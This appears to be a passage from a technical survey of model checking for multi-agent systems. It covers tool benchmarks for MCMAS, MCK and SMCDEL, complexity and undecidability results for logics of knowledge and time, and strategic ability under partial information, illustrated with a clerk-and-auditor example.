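Lomuscio and Raimondi's *MCMAS*, an earlier paper on the tool, used the dining cryptographers, a protocol by which a group learns whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning which one. The check took 0.37 seconds with three cryptographers. With eight, the model had about 10³⁶ states, and the check took about eight hours and about 450 megabytes of memory.

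By 2015 the program was much faster. Lomuscio and colleagues tested it on this protocol against MCK, an older tool from another group, and MCTK, an extension of the temporal model checker NuSMV. They adapted the models so that all three tools had the same number of variables, and stopped any run after 24 hours.

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 s | 1.4 s | 0.02 s |
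| 10 | 0.09 s | 75 s | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 47,937 s | 35 s |
| 30 | 1.5 s | no answer | 2.9 s |
| 50 | 13 s | no answer | 72 s |
| 60 | 14 s | no answer | no answer |

The developers of MCMAS ran this comparison themselves, on one protocol and with the software of the time, so it is weak evidence about which tool is better in general. They also compared MCMAS with NuSMV on formulas without knowledge operators. With 100 cryptographers, NuSMV took 118 seconds and MCMAS took 186. With 250, NuSMV had not finished after 24 hours, while MCMAS took 3,040 seconds.

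In the other test cases, the number of agents was a poor guide to running time. In a version of the muddy children puzzle, MCMAS checked that a child who claims to know that it is muddy does know it. This took half a second for 20 children and about seven minutes for 100. A puzzle about prisoners visiting a room with a light switch took 1.7 to 2.4 hours for only 25 prisoners, depending on the variable order. In a puzzle about a horse race, one variable order took 2,450 seconds for 35 horses but only 224 for 40. Another took 525 seconds for 35 and gave no answer for 40. Lomuscio and colleagues attribute the quick result for 40 horses to that model's more regular structure, which suits decision diagrams.

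Outside puzzles, researchers used MCMAS to check security protocols. They wrote a compiler that translated protocol descriptions into ISPL, and the tool confirmed known bugs in some key-establishment protocols and verified others. Another compiler handled a contract for buying software and hardware, whose model had about a million reachable states. MCMAS showed within seconds that as long as the client keeps to the contract, he knows that either the system is correctly installed or someone will pay a penalty.

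### MCK and consensus protocols

Unlike MCMAS, MCK lets the user choose the semantics of knowledge. It offers observational semantics, clock semantics and a limited form of perfect recall, which covered only one agent as of 2015.

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) applies MCK with clock semantics to a standard problem in distributed computing. Each of n computers has a preferred value, and up to t of them may crash. Those that keep working must all choose the same value in the same round. In each round of FloodSet, a textbook protocol, every computer sends out all the values it has seen. After t + 1 rounds, it chooses the lowest.

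A computer can choose a value once it is common knowledge among the working computers, assuming that computer is working too, that some computer started with that value. Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to check whether this condition first holds after t + 1 rounds. With three computers (n = 3), two of which may crash (t = 2), it can hold after two rounds instead of three. Working computers can disagree about the values only while some computer crashes in every round. After n − 1 such rounds, only one computer is left, so there can be no disagreement. If a round passes without a crash, all the computers still working have the same values. So n − 1 rounds are enough when t is at least n − 1.

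MCK can also find the rule itself. The user writes a program with a placeholder for the test "do I know enough to decide?", and MCK computes which local states should pass it. This takes longer than checking a proposed rule. Alpturer and colleagues therefore suggest computing the rule for very small systems, guessing the general pattern, checking the guess on slightly larger systems, and proving it by hand.

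Checking time rises steeply with the number of computers. FloodSet took under 0.3 seconds to check with three computers and up to 72 seconds with five. With six, of which two may crash, MCK gave no answer within the ten-minute limit. A version in which each computer also counts the messages it receives failed at five. In earlier tests, some runs had not finished after two days. With n computers, each round of these protocols involves n(n − 1) messages, and Alpturer and colleagues note that decision diagrams can usually handle only 100 to 200 variables. This is a rule of thumb, since MCMAS handled more than 500 in the muddy children puzzle, and much depends on how regular the set of states is.

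The knowledge operators make checking much slower. For one of the more complicated protocols, MCK could not check the knowledge condition within ten minutes, even for three computers. Another MCK method, which searches for violations with a solver for Boolean formulas, checked the purely temporal requirements for five computers in about two minutes, but it cannot handle the common-knowledge condition.

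### SMCDEL and the choice of representation

SMCDEL is a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which has operators for events that change what agents know, such as the father's announcement to the muddy children. A DEL model describes possible worlds at one moment rather than runs, and each event turns one model into another.

The valve's model has three parts: the variables v, w and r; a "state law" that defines which combinations are possible (r is true exactly when v is true or w is false); and the variables each agent observes, which for the valve agent is only r. SMCDEL evaluates K p by checking whether p is true for all values of the unobserved variables that the state law allows, given the observed values. This gives the same result as the labelling algorithm. A truthful public announcement that "the sensor works" adds w to the state law. Then r is true exactly when v is,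 so the agent knows that the valve is open when the sensor reads "open".

The model contains no rule for how the system moves from state to state, so the modeller must list the possible combinations directly. SMCDEL also accepts models in which an arbitrary formula relates each world to those the agent considers possible. This is useful for beliefs that may be false, but the modeller then chooses the relation freely again, so the semantics is no longer grounded in the agent's local state.

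In November 2025, Behnke and colleagues compared decision diagrams with another compact format, the mental program, which turns the actual world into one the agent considers possible. For the valve agent, this small program would be "set v to anything, set w to anything, then check the state law". The less an agent observes, the longer the program gets. Diagrams instead grow as the agent observes more, because the formula has to require that each observed variable stay the same.

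Behnke and colleagues proved that any translation from mental programs to diagrams makes some programs exponentially larger, and they suspect the same of the other direction. Evaluating formulas is equally hard in the worst case for both formats. SMCDEL's method may need an enormous diagram after an announcement, while the alternative that Behnke and colleagues describe always needs little memory but may take exponential time to evaluate K. They report that diagrams do well in benchmarks against plain lists of worlds, but there is not yet practical evidence on whether diagrams or mental programs are better. They plan to test the two against each other and eventually add the new code to SMCDEL.

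Others are working on how users describe agents. In *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe agents as processes that send each other data and knowledge over named channels, and give their own algorithm for checking formulas about knowledge and strategies.

### What a "true" verdict covers

When a tool such as MCMAS returns "true", the formula holds in every initial state of the model. This covers all runs, including infinitely long ones, which testing cannot do. Raimondi suggests that temporal logic became popular with engineers partly because the paths in a model correspond so clearly to a program's executions, and that grounded semantics gives K a similar link. But the result concerns the user's description of the machine, and the link depends on that description being correct. If the engineer leaves out the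 stuck sensor, the computation is still correct, but the monitor on the real plant can report an open valve when the valve is closed.

Extra states cause a different problem. They can only remove an agent's knowledge of plain facts, so if an agent knows such a fact in a model with too many states, it also knows it in the correct model. A modeller who wants to show that an agent knows a plain fact should therefore include every state that might occur. This approach is wrong for showing that an agent does not know something, as in a secrecy check, since an impossible state may be the only reason the agent seems ignorant. If a formula requires both knowledge and ignorance, neither including nor omitting doubtful states is safe.

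Some errors come from the tool's input format. In MCMAS, numbers have a fixed range, and if a calculation goes outside that range, the program silently replaces the result with a value inside it, so the model may behave in unintended ways. The labelling algorithm also assumes that every state has a successor. MCMAS can check for out-of-range calculations and for states without successors, but the user has to turn these checks on.

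A "false" verdict is easier to follow up than a "true" one, because it comes with a counterexample that an engineer can compare with the real system. If MCMAS shows a closed valve with a stuck sensor, the engineer can find out whether the sensor can stick. A "true" verdict on a formula like the ones above comes with no such example.

A model checking result also applies only to the number of agents in the model. MCK's results on FloodSet covered a few computers, and Alpturer and colleagues needed a separate proof to show that the earlier stopping rule is correct for every n and t.

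## The cost of checking knowledge over time

The running times in the last section are for particular tools and puzzles. Complexity theory describes how fast time or memory must grow in the worst case, whichever program does the checking. For formulas about knowledge and time, this growth depends mainly on what the agents remember and on how often a formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's.

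### How to measure the cost

The results below sort problems into these classes:

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| PTIME | Problems a program can solve in time that grows like a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² |
| PH, the polynomial hierarchy | Questions such as "is there an x such that every y passes a PTIME test?", with any fixed number of switches between "there is" and "every" |
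| PSPACE | Problems a program can solve with memory that grows like a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes |
| EXPSPACE | The same with memory that grows like 2 to such a power |
| k-EXPSPACE | The same with k exponentials stacked on each other, so that 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE and 1-EXPSPACE is EXPSPACE |

Each class contains the ones above it. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is also larger than PTIME, but nobody has proved it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input.

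The results below assume that the input to model checking is a formula and a model that lists every state and transition. Users of MCMAS instead write a program, and each yes-or-no variable in it can double the number of states. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states can therefore take time exponential in the length of the program, so a tool can be too slow even when the problem is in PTIME.

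### Results for each kind of memory

The alternation depth of a formula measures how often nested knowledge operators switch agents. "Ann knows p" has depth 1. So does "Ann knows that she does not know p", because the agent stays the same. "Bob knows that Ann knows p" has depth 2. Side-by-side operators don't increase the depth, so "Ann knows p or Bob knows q" has depth 1. Many useful requirements have depth 1, including "whenever the agent asserts p, it knows p".

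The table gives the main results of *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024), which combines earlier results with new proofs.

| Semantics | Formulas | CTLK | LTLK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | with or without common knowledge | PTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Clock | with or without common knowledge | between PH and PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
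| Perfect recall, synchronous or asynchronous | alternation depth at most k (k ≥ 1), no common knowledge | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall, synchronous or asynchronous | with common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |

The complexity entries for observational semantics are the same as for CTL and LTL without knowledge operators, because the labelling algorithm handles K with one more pass over the states.

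Model checking CTLK with clock semantics is in PSPACE, but nobody knows whether it is PSPACE-complete. The entry for this problem corrects the conference version of the work, *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019), which listed it as PSPACE-complete, a result that Huang and van der Meyden had announced. Their proof showed only that the problem is at least as hard as each level of PH, where a level allows a fixed number of switches between "there is" and "every". Van der Meyden confirmed this to Bozzelli and colleagues.

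Model checking LTLK is PSPACE-complete with a clock, and also with perfect recall at knowledge depth 1, just like plain LTL. *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* points out that knowledge still makes the problem harder as the model grows. Checking an LTL formula takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the model, which is acceptable in practice because formulas are short and models are large. With perfect recall, however, the problem is PSPACE-hard in the size of the model even for one fixed formula about a single agent. With a clock, for every level of the polynomial hierarchy there is a fixed formula that makes the problem hard for that level.

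### Tracking what an observer considers possible

An agent with perfect recall can have infinitely many local states, so the labelling algorithm can't list them all. It can instead use the agent's information set, which contains the states the agent considers possible.

*Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) uses a weighing puzzle to illustrate how knowledge grows. One of coins 1 to 5 is false and is either lighter or heavier than the others. Coin 6 is known to be good. The agent may use a balance twice. At the start there are ten possibilities, since any of the five coins may be light or heavy. Suppose the agent weighs coins 1 and 2 against coins 5 and 6, and the first pair is lighter. Only three possibilities remain: coin 1 is light, coin 2 is light, or coin 5 is heavy. The agent then weighs coin 1 against coin 2. If one is lighter, it is the false coin, and if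 they balance, coin 5 is false. If the agent had forgotten the first weighing and coin 1 came out lighter in the second, it could not tell whether coin 1 is light or coin 2 is heavy.

The powerset construction builds these sets into the model. Each state of the new model consists of a state of the old model and one information set for each agent. When the system takes a step, the new model updates every agent's set. An agent knows a plain fact exactly when the fact holds in every state in the agent's current set, so the checker no longer needs the history.

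The new model can be much larger than the original because each of its states combines an original state with one set of states per agent. A system with 10 states has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of states, counting the empty set, which never occurs. The new model therefore has up to 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 states with one agent, and up to 10 × 1,024 × 1,024, about ten million, with two. A particular system may stay far below these limits. Shilov and Garanina's puzzle has 40 states and so about a trillion sets, but no set that arises in it has more than ten members.

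At depth 1, the checker can follow one run at a time instead of writing out the new model. It keeps only the current state and the current information sets, and an information set for a 10-state system takes 10 bits. If some run has the property the checker is looking for, so does a run that ends in a repeating loop. Bozzelli and colleagues bound the lengths of the loop and the part before it, so the search can stop at those limits. For one agent, 10 states and a formula with five subformulas, both lengths are below 10 × 2¹⁵ = 327,680 steps, and a counter up to that number needs only 19 bits. The search may take very long, but it uses little memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

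### Why switching agents is expensive

The formula "the technician knows that the valve agent knows that the valve is open" has depth 2. The technician sees only whether the sensor works. Suppose that both agents have perfect recall and that a sensor never changes between working and stuck. The technician's information set contains the combinations of valve and sensor states that he considers possible, which isn't enough to decide what the valve agent knows. Two histories may both end with an open valve and a working sensor, but if the valve agent has read "closed" at some point in only one of them, it knows only in that history that the valve is open.

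The checker therefore has to track which information sets the valve agent might have, along with the possible states of the valve and sensor. It does this in steps:

1. Build the powerset model.
2. Mark every state of it in which the valve agent knows that the valve is open with a new basic fact, q.
3. Replace that part of the formula with q. The formula is now "the technician knows q", which has depth 1.
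4. Check the shorter formula on the larger model, again with perfect recall.

The last step needs information sets over the powerset model. With two agents and 10 states, that model has up to about ten million states, so the number of states in a second powerset model could have more than six million digits. The checker avoids writing out the second model by following runs as before, but it must still store sets of states from the first. Each further switch of agent adds another layer and another exponential. Since the checker never has to write out the last layer, depth k takes k − 1 exponentials of memory. Nesting K for the same agent adds no layer, because an agent has the same information set in all the situations it cannot distinguish.

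No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Bozzelli and colleagues prove this with a puzzle about covering a corridor with coloured tiles so that touching edges match. The corridor's width is n at depth 1, 2ⁿ at depth 2, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ at depth 3. For n = 5, these widths are 5, 32 and 4,294,967,296. Deciding whether a covering exists is complete for PSPACE, EXPSPACE and 2-EXPSPACE respectively. At each depth, a single formula about two agents can express the puzzle, and the accompanying model stays small. If a formula may switch agents any number of times, no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the running time, so the problem is non-elementary.

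### Why common knowledge makes the problem undecidable

Each K in a formula lets the checker move from one situation to others that some agent cannot distinguish from it. With ten K's, the checker makes at most ten such moves in a row, but common knowledge covers chains of any length. In 1999 Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov proved that common knowledge therefore makes model checking undecidable for linear time with perfect recall and at least two agents. Shilov and Garanina give the corresponding result for branching time.

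The proof makes such a chain carry out a computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape, which it reads and writes one cell at a time. Its configuration consists of the tape's contents, the machine's position on the tape and its internal state. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt, so no model checker can do so either.

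In a simplified version of the construction, two agents, Left and Right, have perfect recall. The system writes two rows of symbols, adding one symbol to each row at every moment, until it ends both rows together. Left sees only the left row and Right sees only the right row, though both see when the rows end. Each row describes a configuration of the machine, with one symbol per tape cell. In some runs, called copy runs, the two rows are the same. In the others, called step runs, the right row is the configuration one step after the left row. A finite system can enforce these rules because one step of the machine changes the tape only near its current position, so the system needs to store only the last few symbols. Neither agent sees which kind of run it is in.

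Call the machine's successive configurations C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, and suppose the actual run is the step run from C₀ to C₁.

- Right has seen C₁, so Right cannot rule out the copy run with C₁ in both rows.
- In that copy run, Left has seen C₁, so Left could not rule out the step run from C₁ to C₂.
- In that step run, Right has seen C₂, so Right could not rule out the copy run with C₂ in both rows.

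The chain continues in this way, and every two links advance the machine by one step. It can also run backwards, but all its configurations still lead to the same outcome because each has only one successor. So the machine, started in C₀, does not halt within a tape as long as the rows exactly when it is common knowledge, at the end of the rows, that neither row contains a halting configuration.

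Consider the formula "on some run that starts from C₀, the rows eventually end and it is not common knowledge that neither contains a halting configuration". It is true exactly when the machine halts, because "eventually" allows rows of any length and a machine that halts has used only finitely many cells. A program that could check all such formulas would therefore solve the halting problem.

The argument needs perfect recall, because agents that remember only the present symbol cannot compare whole rows. It also needs "eventually" or "until", because a formula that can only use "next" can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead, which limits the length of the tape. Shilov and Garanina report that without "until" the linear-time problem with common knowledge is PSPACE-complete.

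Finally, each agent must see something the other doesn't. If Left saw both rows, Right would consider possible every situation that Left did, so a chain could never leave the set where Right started. *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2012) uses this idea to define a logic whose model checking is decidable, though still non-elementary. The logic allows conditions defined by fixed points, as common knowledge can be, but a fixed-point definition can mix two agents' knowledge only when one agent observes everything the other does.

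### Systems and formulas that cost less

With perfect recall and one agent, model checking LTLK is PSPACE-complete, because the knowledge operators in a formula never switch from one agent to another. The modeller can build finite memory into the states, and Bozzelli and colleagues note that for a fixed number of agents the complexity is then the same as without memory. The extra complexity of perfect recall arises when the agents' memory has no limit.

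Checking knowledge with perfect recall is also feasible for many agents if they communicate only by synchronous broadcast, where everyone receives every message at the same moment. Engelhardt and colleagues give the example of bridge, in which all players hear each bid and see each card played. Another example is a set of processors attached to a shared bus. Agents may have private information, such as a hand of cards, but an agent's updates to it may depend only on what the agent currently observes and the new broadcast, and may not affect other agents' private information.

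The checker can then keep one record for all the agents. For each possible starting state, the record contains the states the system could be in now, given the broadcasts so far. With 10 states, the record takes at most 100 bits. Each agent's knowledge follows from this record and the agent's private information, so nested knowledge needs no further layers. Checking even common knowledge stays within PSPACE, because every situation in a chain shares the same record. The system with Left and Right is not of this kind, since each receives an endless stream of symbols that the other never sees.

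Checking knowledge also takes less computation when agents never learn, and so never rule out a run. For synchronous perfect recall with common knowledge, Bozzelli and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable in general but in PSPACE under the no-learning condition. If the agents start from a single known state, they always consider the same situations possible, so one set of states is enough for all of them. For asynchronous perfect recall without learning, the exact complexity is open, and so is whether the problem is decidable with common knowledge.

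Restricting the formulas instead of the system can also make checking faster. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio consider formulas about knowledge and the past, but not the future. In a positive formula, "not" applies only to basic facts, and the rest consists of "and", "or", K, "at the previous moment" and "at every moment so far". To refute the positive formula "Bob knows that Ann knows p", the checker needs three histories: the actual one, a second that Bob cannot distinguish from it, and a third that Ann cannot distinguish from the second and that ends with p false. It can build all three side by side, one step at a time, and remember only their current states, so it does not need information sets. A 10-state system has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of these states. The checking time is polynomial in the number of states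 however deeply the K's are nested, although it grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

In Cohen and Lomuscio's example, a sender passes a bit to a receiver over a channel that delivers it either at once or one step late. Once the receiver has held the bit for n steps, a positive statement with n nested levels of "the receiver knows that the sender knows" that the receiver holds the bit is true. For n = 1 and a system with 10 states, their bound for checking this statement is 10¹² computation steps, while the earlier procedures they describe would build a model with at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states, about 10³⁰⁸.

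The converse, that n levels of knowledge never arise in fewer than n steps, has the K's in the "if" part. To refute it, the checker must show that the receiver does have the knowledge, so one history is no longer enough. It must verify that no indistinguishable history is a counterexample, which once more requires tracking sets of states. The time is then exponential in the size of the system, but again deeper nesting adds no further exponentials.

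### Past operators and probability

Bollig and colleagues proved in July 2026 that model checking with synchronous perfect recall is EXPSPACE-complete even at depth 1 when the logic has both past and future operators. Without past operators, it is PSPACE-complete. Their logic also allows time limits such as "within 10 steps", but the problem is EXPSPACE-hard even without them, with one agent and a single K.

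To answer questions about the past, the observer has to track pairs, each combining a system state with the state of an automaton, a machine that records the history the formula depends on. For "once a fault occurred", two automaton states are enough, and an information set for a 10-state system grows from 10 bits to 20. But the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. If a formula requires 1,024 automaton states, a single set for the same system takes 10,240 bits. This growth comes from the length of the formula, so short requirements about faults or secrets avoid the largest increases.

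Adding probabilities removes the finite bound. Suppose the valve's sensor is stuck for the whole run with probability 1%, and the valve is open with probability one half at each moment, independently of other moments. A stuck sensor always reads "open", while a working one does so half the time, so each "open" reading doubles the odds that the sensor is stuck. After six consecutive "open" readings, the probability that it is stuck is about 39%, and after seven it is about 56%. The information set stays the same, but the probability takes a new value at every moment, so no finite collection of sets can record it.

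Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, proved that the problem is undecidable with synchronous perfect recall, even for very simple formulas about one agent's probabilities. Their proof requires temporal operators with unlimited reach, such as "eventually". When formulas look only a fixed number of steps ahead, some cases are known to be decidable.

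With clock semantics, the agent's history doesn't matter, but checking knowledge over time is still hard. In a finite system with fixed transition probabilities, the probability of a fact at moment m follows a linear recurrence, a rule that computes each number in a sequence from a fixed number of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Checking whether the probability is ever exactly one half therefore means checking whether such a sequence ever reaches a certain value. This is the Skolem problem, whose decidability has been open since the 1930s. The best positive result that Van der Meyden and Patra cite avoids it by excluding a small set of thresholds. They prove that model checking becomes undecidable once formulas can multiply and add probabilities, which they say comes up naturally when an agent conditions on what it observes.

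## Strategic ability under partial information

The formulas in the last two sections describe what happens when a system runs. Someone planning an audit also needs to know what an agent could bring about if it tried, for example whether a clerk could hide a payment from an auditor indefinitely. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, has an operator for this. Written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and followed by a temporal goal, it means that the agents in group A have a strategy that achieves the goal whatever the other agents do. ATLK adds the knowledge operators, so it can express

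⟨⟨a⟩⟩ always not K_b p

Read aloud, this is "agent a can ensure that auditor b never knows p, whatever anyone else does".

Suppose a clerk may keep a second set of books. If he does, he puts them in the left or the right drawer every night. Every morning the auditor opens the drawer she has noted in her diary, then notes one for the next day. Let p be "there is a second set of books". The auditor knows p once she has seen the books. An empty drawer doesn't settle whether p is true, because the run space also contains runs in which there is no second set.

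If the clerk can't read the diary, he can't ensure that the auditor never knows p, because whatever he plans, she may happen to open the right drawer. She can't ensure that she finds the books either, because he may happen to avoid her every time. So even if the clerk can't guarantee secrecy, it doesn't follow that the auditor can guarantee discovery.

### Uniform strategies and guessing

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every situation. It is uniform if it gives the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot distinguish. For example, one evening the diary says either "left" or "right", and the clerk's local state is the same in both cases.

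| Clerk's strategy | Diary says "left" | Diary says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Use the drawer that is not in the diary (not uniform) | safe | safe |
| Always use the left drawer (uniform) | found | safe |
| Always use the right drawer (uniform) | safe | found |

The non-uniform strategy always works, but the clerk could follow it only by guessing correctly every night. A model checker that allows such strategies reports that he has an ability he doesn't have.

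MCMAS supports both readings. Without the uniformity assumption, "true" means that the group's actions could achieve the goal if its members happened to choose well. Lomuscio and colleagues explain that, with the assumption, MCMAS considers a set of restricted models, in each of which an agent always takes the same action in the same local state. A formula is true if at least one of these models satisfies it in every initial state. If both diary entries are possible initially, "the clerk can ensure that the auditor does not find the books tomorrow" is true without uniformity and false with it. The number of uniform strategies grows quickly with the number of local states, and an agent with 20 local states and two actions in each has 2²⁰, about a million.

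Even with uniform strategies, "can" is ambiguous. Suppose the diary entry is "left". The uniform strategy "always use the right drawer" will keep the books safe tomorrow, but the clerk has no way of knowing that he should choose it. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an objective reading, in which a designer asks whether a working strategy exists, from a subjective one, in which the agents themselves reason about it. The clerk can keep the books safe tomorrow on the objective reading but not on the subjective one, which requires his strategy to work from every situation he considers possible.

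### Whether the auditor knows the plan

In ATLK, K_b p requires p to hold in every situation the system allows that agent b cannot distinguish from the actual one, including situations that could not arise if agent a followed its strategy. Suppose the clerk (a) leaves a light on exactly when he has a second set of books (p). An auditor (b) who knows this habit can infer p from the light. But she doesn't know p by the formal definition, because the model also contains runs in which the light is on and there is no second set of books.

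An example from Belardinelli and colleagues has this problem. In their version of the muddy children puzzle, the father may say "at least one of you is muddy" or deny it, whether or not this is true. They claim that he can ensure that every child eventually knows whether it is muddy by making the first statement at step i exactly when child i is muddy. A child who knows this code does learn the answer. But their definition of K also counts histories in which the father makes the same statements and that child's forehead is different, so no child ever knows and the formula is false.

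To test whether a secret p stays hidden from an auditor who may work out the agent's strategy, an analyst should first restrict the run space to runs in which the agent follows that strategy, and then check whether the auditor ever knows p.

### The cost of checking strategies

With perfect information, where agents see the whole global state, the labelling algorithm extends easily to ATL. To check "group A can ensure that p is always true", the algorithm starts with the states where p holds. It then keeps only those where the group has a joint action that guarantees the next state is also in the set, whatever the others do, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking.

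This fails under partial information because it chooses an action for each state separately. In the example, the clerk has a safe action for each diary entry, so the algorithm keeps both states, although no single action is safe in both. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, collect the complexity results for ATL:

| What each agent bases its choice on | Model checking ATL |
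|---|---|
| The whole global state, with or without memory of earlier ones | PTIME-complete |
| Its own present local state | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Everything it has observed so far | undecidable |

Δ₂ᵖ, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains the problems that a PTIME program can solve given answers to questions of the form "is there an x that passes this PTIME test?". Here x is a uniform strategy. The test removes every transition that doesn't fit the strategy and checks the temporal goal on what remains. This test is quick, but finding the right strategy is hard because there are exponentially many. The program evaluates nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operators from the inside out, as the labelling algorithm does with K.

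### A Turing machine run by two agents

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced the undecidability result for perfect recall, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Others repeated it for years, but nobody published a formal proof until Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, they build a system with three agents in which the formula "agents 1 and 2 can ensure that ok is always true" holds exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. The basic fact "ok" becomes false as soon as agent 1 or 2 makes a mistake.

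Each run follows a single place on the tape, which is a cell, a gap between two cells, or the left border. All the runs at one moment together make up the tape, and no state of the system contains the whole of it. Agent 3 picks the place by starting at the border and deciding at each step whether to stop or go further right. Agents 1 and 2 don't see these decisions, but agent 1 gets a signal whenever agent 3 reaches a new cell, and agent 2 gets one whenever agent 3 reaches a new gap.

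| Place the run follows | Signals to agent 1 | Signals to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left border | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gap 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cell 3 | 3 | 2 |

Because the signals come at fixed moments, agent 1 cannot distinguish a cell from the gap to its right. Agent 2 cannot distinguish a gap from the cell to its right, or the border from cell 1. Uniformity then forces each agent to act the same way in neighbouring places it cannot distinguish, and this carries information along the tape.

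Suppose the machine is at cell 4 in state q, and its rule is to write the symbol x, change to state r and move right. The system simulates this as follows:

1. In the run for cell 4, only the action "q to r, right" by agent 1 keeps ok true. It changes the cell's content to x.
2. Agent 1 must do the same in the run for gap 4, so that gap now holds the instruction.
3. At the next moment, in the run for gap 4, only the same action by agent 2 keeps ok true. It clears the gap.
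4. Agent 2 must do the same in the run for cell 5, so the machine is now at cell 5 in state r.

In the other places, both agents must do nothing to keep ok true. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, no action in the run for its current cell keeps ok true, so the agents fail. If it never halts, they can keep ok true forever.

Agents 1 and 2 can succeed with a simple strategy in which each counts its signals, simulates the machine and looks up what to do. Dima and Ţiplea therefore attribute the undecidability to the two interlocking views. The cells and gaps form a chain much like the one that made common knowledge undecidable in the last section, although this formula contains no knowledge operator. Without perfect recall the chain would break, because the agents could not count their signals.

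The construction needs two cooperating agents who see different things. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) points out that the problem is decidable if all members of a group have the same information. A lone clerk is the simplest case. To check whether he can keep p from the auditor, a program can first add her information set to every state, so that "she does not know p" becomes a basic fact about the state. It can then track the clerk's own information set and look for actions that keep this fact true in every state he considers possible. For a system with 10 states, the first step gives up to 10,240 states, and the clerk may have up to 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ − 1 information sets over them, so this method is infeasible in the worst case.

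### Hierarchies of observers

Berthon and colleagues prove that ATL with perfect recall remains decidable for groups whose members see different things if the agents form a hierarchy, in which each agent observes at least as much as the next one down. The hierarchy breaks the chain in Dima and Ţiplea's undecidability proof. If agent 2 also received agent 1's signals, it could distinguish gap 4 from cell 5 and would not have to act the same way in both.

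The hierarchy may rank agents by what they have learned so far instead of what they can see at each moment. It may also change during a run, so that one agent is better informed at first and another later. However, the complexity is non-elementary even for a fixed hierarchy.

For an audit, the agents that matter are the ones trying to keep the secret, because the formula already allows the auditor any behaviour. A hierarchy among them is plausible if a supervisor reads everything a subordinate reads. It fails if two colluding clerks each receive private letters and don't share the contents.

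### Public actions

Another restriction is that every agent can see all actions. Belardinelli and colleagues define this to mean that if an agent cannot distinguish two states, and the agents act differently in them, then that agent can distinguish the resulting states. Two histories can therefore look the same to an agent only if they contain the same actions, and the agent can be uncertain only about how the system started. With 1,000 initial states, an agent never considers more than 1,000 histories possible, however long the system runs.

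Under this restriction, Belardinelli and colleagues show that model checking is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Their result covers ATL*, which allows more complicated temporal goals than ATL, extended with operators for individual, distributed and common knowledge. Model checking ATL* with perfect information and no knowledge operators has the same complexity. Their examples include poker, auctions and the game of battleships, in which players hide their ships at the start and then call out every shot.

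The restriction to public actions suits an audit only when the secret predates the audit and everyone can see everything that happens once it begins, as with a shared ledger that nobody can alter. In the drawer example, the clerk would have to hide the books in front of the auditor. If all actions in a model are public by assumption, a verdict that nobody can deceive the auditor doesn't apply to an agent that can act unobserved.

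Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) later relaxed this in *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions*, which shows that the problem stays decidable if all actions become public after some fixed moment. This could describe clerks who agree on a story before the auditor arrives, but not clerks who keep passing notes during the audit. However, the memory required can grow as a stack of exponentials whose height increases with the length of the formula. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* addresses collusion more directly and proves decidability for a class of systems in which processes can share data privately.

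### Approximate answers

When a system meets none of these restrictions, easier problems can still settle some cases. If a group can't keep a plain fact true with perfect information, it can't do so with partial information either, and the perfect-information check takes only polynomial time. If the group can keep the fact true with a uniform strategy that uses no memory, it can also do so with perfect recall, since agents can ignore what they remember.

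Both tests may be inconclusive. For example, a clerk who could read the diary could ensure that the auditor never finds the books, but no memoryless uniform strategy ensures this, so neither test determines whether a clerk with perfect recall could. In this small example, one can see directly that he could not.

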